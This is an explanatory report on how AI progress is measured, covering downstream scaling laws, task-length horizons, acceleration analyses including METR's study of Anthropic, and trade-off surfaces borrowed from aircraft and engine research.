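Du and colleagues' curves suggest that one could forecast an ability by predicting the next model's loss and reading the expected score off the curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often this kind of forecast is possible. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, followed a simple curve that one could extend to larger models.

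The other 28 tasks were irregular in different ways. On some, models got worse as their loss fell, or got better and then worse. Other tasks had very noisy results or no visible trend, and some followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its lower end. Only the tasks with S-shaped curves resemble emergence, so these results don't show that 61 percent of abilities appear suddenly.

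The same task could also look regular in one study and irregular in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no apparent trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. On one question-answering task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets seemed better at a given loss.

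Poor training of the small models may cause some of the irregularity. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. When they kept the best of only four combinations at each size, they could not see even the scaling law for loss. It became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models were also more sensitive to these settings than large ones. A developer who tries the same small number of combinations at every size may therefore hurt the small models' performance most, which could make progress look sudden as models grow.

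Loss is a much poorer guide when the models come from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The rank correlation with the models' scores on hard reasoning benchmarks was only 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' results, because they trained all their models on the same text.

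Patel and colleagues looked for a better predictor by giving the models worked solutions to read. They recorded, for example, how often the next token of the solution was among a model's five most likely guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still be able to follow a solution it is given, so this kind of measure can show progress while the benchmark score is still near zero. A combination of such measures reached a rank correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks that were not used to choose it.

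They also used these measures from the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. However, their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and they did not test it on agents' work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of scores that models reach after post-training instead of a single expected score.

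Noise in the measure also makes forecasting harder. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 training runs and had 11 language models and several statistical methods predict the rest of each run from its first fifth. On their scale, a forecast that repeats the last observed value scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The best forecaster scored 0.66 on loss curves but only 0.43 on the reward curves of reinforcement learning. No forecaster could reliably identify the runs that would later fail.

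### Small gains per step and long tasks

The arithmetic behind Schaeffer and colleagues' argument has a different consequence for long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used it to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. To find the length at which the success rate is s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H ln p = ln s, and so

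H = ln s / ln p

For success rates of 50 and 80 percent, the formula gives these lengths:

| Step accuracy | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The first improvement in step accuracy is 9 percentage points, the next is 0.9 and the last is 0.09, yet each multiplies the task length at 50 percent success by about ten. When step accuracy is close to 1, that length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Ord's half-life model of time horizons has the same form, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

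A benchmark of short questions can therefore show smaller and smaller gains while the length of task a model can finish keeps doubling. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then a list of words, and asking for the sum of the matching numbers. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If the formula applied exactly, their step accuracies would be 99.99 and 99.95 percent. A test of single additions could hardly distinguish the two models, although GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long.

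### Errors that cluster and errors that agents fix

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task, and any of these assumptions could be false.

If an agent attempts ten tasks of ten steps each and gets 90 of the 100 steps right, its step accuracy is 90 percent, but its task success rate depends on where the errors fall. If errors are independent, the success rate would be about 35 percent. If all ten errors fall in the same task, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the instructions, nine of the ten tasks succeed, and if each task has one error, none succeed. Step accuracy is the same in all three cases, so an analyst needs to know how errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

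Sinha and colleagues found that the chance of an error can also rise during a task. In another version of the exercise, models received one word at a time and had to update a running total without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model's success rate fell below 50 percent within 15 steps. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, that drop would have taken 69 steps.

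To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the models' earlier answers. The more wrong answers they put in, the more mistakes the models made later. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Agents that correct themselves break the formula in the other direction. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm. Only 0.1 percent of steps then contain an error that ruins the task. In general, if r is the share of errors repaired, the formula becomes

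H = ln s / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

When p is 99 percent, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is 69 steps without repairs and 693 with them. A chart of step accuracy would show no progress between the two agents. The new formula still assumes independent errors and ignores the time that repairs take.

Asking a model to check its work doesn't guarantee a high r. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total at every step, one family did better at first, but its accuracy collapsed once the checking had filled its context window. Another family hardly improved, partly because it made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Repairs are probably easier in programming, where an agent can run a test and see that something is broken, than in work where nothing signals the error.

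### A procedure for checking a jump

Suppose a chart shows four successive models finishing 0, 0, 3 and 35 percent of 100 tasks with ten steps each. A reader can check whether progress was sudden as follows.

1. Plot a continuous variable next to the all-or-nothing one, using the same outputs. If the models got 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the steps right, they improved steadily, and the scoring rule accounts for the jump. If step accuracy also leapt between two models, the rule can't be the whole explanation. It is also worth comparing the continuous variable with the result of guessing, as Du and colleagues did with the Brier score.

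2. Check the sample size. A model that fails all 100 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. On ten-step tasks with independent errors, that is consistent with any step accuracy up to about 70 percent, so the two zeros on the chart reveal very little. To see about ten successes from a model that gets half the steps right, a tester would need some 10,000 tasks.

3. Check the spacing of the models. The two largest versions of GPT-3 that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference, and almost any rise looks abrupt across a gap that wide. With open models, researchers can fill the gap by training intermediate sizes or testing versions saved during training. With commercial models they usually can't, and should then report only that the rise took place somewhere between two releases. They should also confirm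 that both models ran with the same harness and reasoning setting.

4. Ask which variable the decision depends on. A company that wants an agent to pay invoices without supervision needs the share of invoices that are entirely right, however abruptly it rose. A laboratory that wants early warning that its models may soon be able to carry out a complete cyberattack should follow the separate steps, because the rate of complete attacks can stay near zero while the steps improve. When it decides whether to release a particular model, it also needs the rate for complete attacks, from enough attempts to distinguish 3 percent from zero.

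## Deciding whether progress is slowing or speeding up

A jump on a chart concerns one or two models, whereas judging whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up means comparing its rate in two periods on the same variable. People have disagreed about this repeatedly since 2024, often because they were following different variables.

### Rates on a logarithmic scale

Suppose an AI's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. It grows by one hour in the first seven months, two in the next seven and four in the seven after that. Progress seems to be accelerating on a chart marked in hours, because the line keeps getting steeper, but the line is straight on a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height. People who argue about time horizons mostly use the logarithmic scale, and they use "faster" to mean that the doubling time has fallen.

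If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year:

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (about 210 days) | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 185 days | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 135 days | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 3.3 | 10 |

Halving the doubling time doubles the number of doublings per year but squares the yearly growth factor. When the doubling time falls from 210 days to 135, progress on the logarithmic scale is about 56 percent faster, although the yearly growth factor nearly doubles. Quoting that near doubling as the increase in speed on the logarithmic scale exaggerates the acceleration.

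The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) already behaves like a logarithm of the horizon, but benchmark percentages are easier to misread. Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that some of his forecasts were too low because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can be as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

### One trend or two

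Choosing convenient endpoints can make progress appear to accelerate. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the ECI rose from about 126 to 130, or roughly 3 points a year. Over the next ten months, ending with the release of o3, it rose by 17 points, or roughly 20 a year. Judging by these three models alone, progress appears to have become six times as fast, a far larger speedup than one gets by fitting a trend to all the leading models.

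A better procedure is to choose the variable and its scale first, then fit both a straight line and a line with a break. The line with a break will always fit past data at least as well because it has more numbers to adjust, so it is more useful to compare how well each line predicts the performance of models that the analyst left out of the fit.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April for four variables: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index of several math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. It tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early models, compared the curve's predictions with the results from the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

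For the first three variables, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual variables, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The results held when Epoch AI changed how it selected models and how it dated progress between releases. These choices matter because a company that releases models more often can appear to improve them faster.

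A single line fit the WeirdML data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three variables that accelerated rely heavily on math and programming, where programs can check the answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

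A one-time jump is easy to confuse with a faster rate. Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year. If a new method adds 6 points at once and the old rate then resumes, the index will be 12 points higher after nine months. It will also be 12 points higher if the rate instead doubles to 16 points a year. After eighteen months, the gain is 18 points in the first case and 24 in the second. An analyst needs several models released after the change to tell which has happened.

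The last step is to compare the trend with the inputs. If an index starts rising twice as fast just as training compute starts growing twice as fast, developers may only be moving along the trade-off surface more quickly by spending more. This partly explains the break in 2024, since OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. A company can keep raising an input that fast only while it is a small part of the budget.

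### The pretraining reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information and other outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. According to these reports, OpenAI employees saw less improvement in the company's next large model, which it later released as GPT-4.5, than they had seen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The evidence was mostly the impressions of people who had used the model. OpenAI did not publish a series of losses that outsiders could plot.

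Smaller gains alone don't show that scaling had stopped working as before. On Hoffmann's curve, each halving of the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute, so gains would shrink even for a developer who followed the curve exactly. To show that pretraining had fallen short, one would have to compare the new model's loss with the loss the curve predicted.

Time horizons kept growing over the same months. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That is a doubling time of about 175 days, somewhat shorter than METR's long-run figure. On the revised tasks, the same two models give a doubling time of about 117 days, although Nguyen and Fithian's flat range may account for part of that growth.

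Both observations can be true, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can lengthen the horizon without lowering the loss on ordinary text. Anyone who took the reports as evidence about pretraining alone may well have been right, but the conclusion that AI as a whole was slowing down was wrong on both the index and the horizon. The index was speeding up at about the time people reached that conclusion.

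### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called it a small advance in intelligence but a much larger one for ordinary users. He thought o1 and o3 had shocked people more, especially o3, whose benchmark results in a December 2024 demonstration were far better than expected.

Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from comparing it with o3 rather than GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI but only 3 points higher than o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. When a company releases several models between whole-numbered versions, each release looks like a small step, even if the yearly rate of progress has not changed.

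In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. By that measure, progress in 2025 was about 50 percent faster than the historical rate.

Greenblatt still lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, from about 25 percent to 15. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring 50 percent horizons of eight hours by the time GPT-5 was released, but METR's original figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 18 minutes. This fell short of what he had thought possible, even though the trend had become faster. Much of the public argument about GPT-5 confused the comparison with expectations and the comparison with the earlier trend.

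Greenblatt also warned that o3 might have been a one-time bump, with progress since then closer to the historical rate. His figures depend on which date is used for o3. He used public release dates, which put o3 in 2025. Using its December 2024 demonstration instead would move its gain into 2024, making progress look faster that year and slower in 2025.

Later measurements make the one-time bump less likely. Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the following two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks, that would give about 18 hours by September 2026. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored that month, is about a working week, or 40 hours. The comparison isn't decisive, because METR changed its tasks again in between, and starting from the upper end of GPT-5's interval, Greenblatt's rate would also give about 40 hours. But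 the ECI also rose faster, taking about 29 months to gain 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 15 months to gain another 24 to Claude Fable 5.2.

Forecasters who expected a return to the older pace underestimated progress. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the older and faster trends. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. It was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most members of the same forecasting panel expected AI to reach an 80 percent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so by April.

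### Anthropic at twice its earlier pace

In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. The main evidence was one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained its results.

METR saw more of the evidence that autumn, when its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that during the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

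The public part of the evidence is a chart of AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models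 to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

In reaching its overall judgment, METR allowed for these problems and used evidence besides the chart. Its central figure was about 2, though not everyone on the team agreed, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. That range is opinion rather than a statistical interval.

METR also compared the trend with Anthropic's inputs. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup, and that other factors probably played a large role when the speedup began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

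Outsiders can't check that explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

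### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speedup of researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that METR's result implies a much larger speedup of the people doing the research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

In this argument, capability is training compute multiplied by the savings from better methods, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add. Suppose compute and methods each contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If methods had already contributed twice as much as compute, doubling the total would require them to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size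 of the speedup and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labor and experiment compute matter equally, and methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labor. Making methods improve two to three times as fast without more compute therefore takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

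In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's figure. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and a researcher who writes code ten times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

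The labor required grows with the square of the speedup in methods, which magnifies the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If compute and methods used to contribute equally, a 1.5-fold overall speedup requires methods to improve twice as fast and labor to increase fourfold. A 2.8-fold speedup requires about 21 times the labor. METR's confidence interval is therefore compatible with anything from a large productivity gain to a transformation of research, and the model's assumptions and AI's share of the credit add further uncertainty.

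Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic had put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. The benchmark data give an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so they can't settle whether the pace is just above or just below 2.

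If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, the pace could keep rising. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the study is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute is evidence against the view that extra labor is nearly useless because compute for experiments is scarce, though this scarcity could still become important later.

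### A late arrival or a second acceleration?

METR's chart alone can't show that AI caused the change. In November 2026, nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The slope of the best ECI scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI, which led the field for a while afterward, sped up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

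Each of the two companies seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two. If coding agents had added a second acceleration to the one from reasoning models, one might expect a company to be moving at about four times its original speed. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

This fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, but conflicts with its view that AI accounts for most of the speedup now. The evidence for the latter view has been redacted. OpenAI's researchers also delegate a lot of work to agents, so if AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should be speeding up again. A second break in its trend would therefore be useful evidence.

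An apparent speedup may also be a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that one could argue from public models alone that progress stepped up once, at Mythos, without a change in its rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out because they continue along a steeper line. Adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

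But the data are also consistent with both a jump and a faster rate of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later to give researchers time to start using the model. METR's finding about training compute may not rule out such a jump, since a company can train one unusually large model without increasing the long-run growth of its compute.

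Inputs other than compute may also have grown. dprkay notes that of the 11 researchers METR quoted, one called hiring the biggest factor in the speedup and another called it one of the two biggest. Spending on AI agents has also risen steeply. At OpenAI, it seems to have doubled in about five weeks of the summer for the tenth of researchers who use agents most, to at least $7,500 a day each at list prices. If Anthropic's spending has followed a similar path, some of the company's acceleration comes from an input that can double only a few more times before becoming unaffordable.

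The evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for the factor of two or for the explanation. Nearly all the estimates are above 1, including those from METR's alternative methods and dprkay's redrawn charts. But they all concern well-specified tasks, and Naam argues that horizons on delegated work have grown more slowly.

### The same periods on four variables

The table below compares these periods. An empty cell means that no published data cover the period, and every cell for loss is empty. Roodman's cost figure is a single average for the years since 2023, so it can't show whether the decline has sped up.

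The horizons were measured on different versions of METR's tasks, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the change from 135 days to 110. The horizon figure in the last row covers models up to January 2026.

| Period | Loss | Index | Doubling time of horizon | Cost at fixed performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | ECI growth roughly doubled from mid-to-late year | 185 days | |
| January to August 2025 | | ECI growth stayed at the faster rate | 135 days | |
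| October 2025 to October 2026 | | Anthropic's AECI grew 1.9 times as fast as before | about 110 days | |
| Since 2023, overall | | two trends predicted ECI better than one | 131 days | fell 13-fold a year |

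## Reporting several variables together

A table with a column for each variable still treats the variables one at a time. Dosi describes a trajectory as movement in the trade-offs between them, so it would be better to measure how the best attainable combinations of values change. Researchers have tried to do this for decades, often for aircraft and their engines.

### Older ways to measure a trade-off surface

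Hedonic price regression uses market prices to weigh a product's characteristics against each other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) quotes Zvi Griliches, a pioneer of the method, on its basic idea, which is to relate the prices of different versions of a product to differences in their characteristics. If laptops with extra memory sell for $100 more than otherwise identical ones, the regression values that memory at $100. If next year's laptop has the extra memory but sells for the same price as this year's laptop without it, a price index based on the regression counts this as a $100 price cut. Berndt and Griliches note that researchers have used such indexes for computers to adjust spending for price changes and to trace the technological frontier.

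The method assumes that price differences reflect differences in what products offer. The innovation researcher Devendra Sahal objected that it works well only for products with distinct features, and poorly where competition does not set the price, according to *An Approach to the Measurement of Technological Change* (Coccia, 2003).

Zhu's hedonic price index for AI fell by about 40 percent a year. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when new models entered the market, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Models may still have improved during that period, but if they did, their posted prices rose by about the regression's estimate of what the improvement was worth.

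In 1973, Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, replaced price with the date a jet engine appeared, and related that date to the engine's characteristics. *Development, acquisition, and operating and support cost methods for aircraft turbine engines* (Birkler and Nelson, 1978) lists the characteristics RAND used: temperature, weight, pressure, fuel consumption and thrust. The combinations of characteristics that the formula assigns to the same year form a flat surface. Nelson and Timson (1974), in *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*, found that including an engine's predicted arrival date also improved estimates of its cost.

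Joseph Martino later fitted an equation of this kind to US fighter jets, which Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, reproduce:

year of first flight = 1938.7 + 5.43M + 4.04F + 0.002P + 0.178R

M is the top speed as a multiple of the speed of sound, F the average number of flying hours between failures, P the payload in pounds, and R the range in miles of the missiles that can hit targets beyond the pilot's sight. Raising M by one makes a jet look 5.4 years more advanced, as does adding about 30 miles of missile range (5.43/0.178 = 30.5). Using the flat surface means assuming that designers can trade speed for missile range at this rate on any aircraft, slow or fast, and that the technology advances at a constant pace.

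Inman and colleagues tested the approach by fitting the equation to only the 19 jets that first flew before 1960, then predicting the dates of seven later ones. The average error was 6.4 years. One of the seven, the F5E, looked very advanced because it flew about five years earlier than predicted. Its designers had achieved this by sacrificing flying range, which the equation did not include. The F5E had the shortest range of any aircraft in the study. Alexander and Mitchell (1984), in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, met the same problem in milling machines, airliners and turbine engines. They concluded that omitted variables make product characteristics an unreliable shortcut to measuring technological change.

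Another RAND method, Dodson's, replaced the flat surface with a curved one. For two characteristics, its equation is

(x₁/a₁)² + (x₂/a₂)² = 1

where a₁ and a₂ are the most that a designer could get of each characteristic by giving up the other entirely. A product with half the maximum of one characteristic can have 87 percent of the maximum of the other. On a flat surface it could have only 50 percent. Martino allowed exponents other than 2, and with an exponent of 4 the figure would be 98 percent. A curve seems more realistic, because the last bit of speed usually costs the most range. But the analyst still chooses the type of curve in advance, as Lim and Anderson (2016), in *Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, object.

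Sahal thought that dates alone were a poor measure of progress, since they could make medieval Europe look more advanced than the Greece of Archimedes. He proposed two alternatives. In the first, the products of a period form a "probability mountain" over the space of characteristics. The mountain's height represents the level of technology, and the difference in height between successive mountains represents progress. In the second, he reduced each period's surface to a point and found that successive points traced a series of S-shaped curves. The first method requires enough products to estimate the mountain's shape, and the second loses the trade-offs that the surface showed.

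Data envelopment analysis compares each product with the best combinations of characteristics that other products have achieved, without requiring the analyst to choose a curve. It weights the characteristics in whatever way favors that product most. With this method, Inman and colleagues reduced the average error for the seven fighters to 3.7 years, although the F5E still gave them a misleading result. The flexible weights can also overrate specialized products. Lim and Anderson rated a 2007 Samsung screen, made for outdoor information displays, at 151 percent of the 2012 frontier.

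*Discontinuities, Convergence and Survival of Inefficient Trajectories in Technical Progress* (Bonaccorsi, Giuri and Pierotti, 2001) applied the method to 114 jet engines, using four characteristics that included fuel consumption and the ratio of thrust to weight. The best engines' combined score rose from about 0.2 in the 1950s to 1 in the 1990s. It jumped visibly three times, but these jumps were much milder than those in single characteristics. Tracking only one characteristic would therefore have made progress look more sudden than it was.

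Manufacturers also kept launching engines well below the frontier, and an engine's score was not closely related to its sales. Some customers valued one characteristic far more than the overall combination. A trade-off surface shows what engineers can build, which may differ from what people buy.

### Building a surface for AI models

The simplest surface is the Pareto frontier, which needs no equation. The analyst measures every model on a few characteristics and discards a model if another is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The remaining models form the frontier. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes this as the usual way to compare language models by error rate and cost.

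The invented example below lists three characteristics for each of five models at each of two dates. Task length is the time a person takes to do the tasks on which the analyst tested the model. Cost is per attempt because success has its own column, and using cost per success would count failures twice.

| Date | Invented model | Success rate | Task length | Cost per attempt | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
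| 1 | A | 90% | 1 hour | $10 | – |
| 1 | B | 60% | 1 hour | $2 | – |
| 1 | C | 60% | 8 hours | $40 | – |
| 1 | D | 50% | 30 minutes | $5 | B |
| 1 | E | 50% | 4 hours | $50 | C |
| 2 | F | 90% | 4 hours | $8 | – |
| 2 | G | 80% | 2 hours | $2 | – |
| 2 | H | 75% | 8 hours | $20 | – |
| 2 | I | 70% | 2 hours | $9 | F |
| 2 | J | 60% | 1 hour | $3 | G |

B beats D on all three characteristics, so D is not on the surface. A and B are both on it, because A succeeds more often and B costs less. The surface consists of A, B and C at the first date and F, G and H at the second.

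The best success rate (90 percent), the longest task (8 hours) and the lowest cost ($2) are the same at both dates, so a chart of any one of them would show no progress. Yet newer models have displaced every model on the old surface. F matches A's success rate on tasks four times as long and costs less, G beats B on success rate and task length at the same cost, and H beats C on success rate at half the cost.

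To measure how far the surface moved, the analyst can take each old model, require two characteristics to be at least as good as that model's, and find the best value of the third available at the second date. This assumes that a model performs at least as well on shorter tasks as on longer ones, at no higher price.

| Old model | Lowest cost | Longest task | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
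| A | $10 → $8 | 1 → 4 hours | 90% → 90% |
| B | $2 → $2 | 1 → 2 hours | 60% → 80% |
| C | $40 → $20 | 8 → 8 hours | 60% → 75% |

Costs halved for buyers who need what C offers but did not fall for those who need what B offers. Task length quadrupled for A's buyers and stayed the same for C's. No single rate of progress describes these changes. Anyone who reports one has chosen, perhaps without noticing, a starting point on the surface and a direction in which to measure progress.

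Some studies join the surviving models with straight lines, which assumes that a buyer can mix them. At the first date, a buyer who sent half of their one-hour tasks to A and half to B would succeed 75 percent of the time at an average cost of $6.

The choice of characteristics matters as much here as it did for the F5E. Leaving one out can make a model look better than it is if its developers sacrificed that characteristic for others. Adding too many makes the surface useless, because almost every model is best at some combination. For example, if the table had a column for speed and D were the fastest model at the first date, D would stay on the surface. Chance can also put a model on the surface through a few lucky answers, since a success rate of 60 percent on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points.

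*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on two characteristics, accuracy on questions about teaching and price per token. It reports that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, nearly matched the best accuracy of April 2024 at less than a four-hundredth of the price. At any given price, the best and worst models differed in accuracy by around 20 percentage points. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that models fall below such a frontier partly because developers also aim for other things, such as speed, which resembles what happened with jet engines.

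### The case for a single number

A surface may not be worth the trouble if models that are good at one thing are usually good at everything else. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found strong evidence of this in the scores of 77 open models on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, math and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on.

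The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80 percent of the variation. The second emphasized math and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three explained about 97 percent.

These few numbers were also useful for forecasting. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that such forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based on compute or parameter counts.

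Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a much weaker first component in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, where it explained about half of the variation. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced math, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining components looked like noise.

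The two percentages are not directly comparable because the data differed. Ruan and colleagues used models that had only been through pretraining, and had almost no missing scores, whereas Epoch AI used benchmarks from 2023 onward and had to estimate the missing scores. Even so, half is far from a complete description.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks also comes from comparing old models with new ones. If every model from 2023 scores about 20 percent on two benchmarks and every model from 2026 scores about 80 percent, the benchmarks will be strongly correlated, even if scores on one don't predict scores on the other among models from the same year. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 within a category, but warns that long time spans raise such figures.

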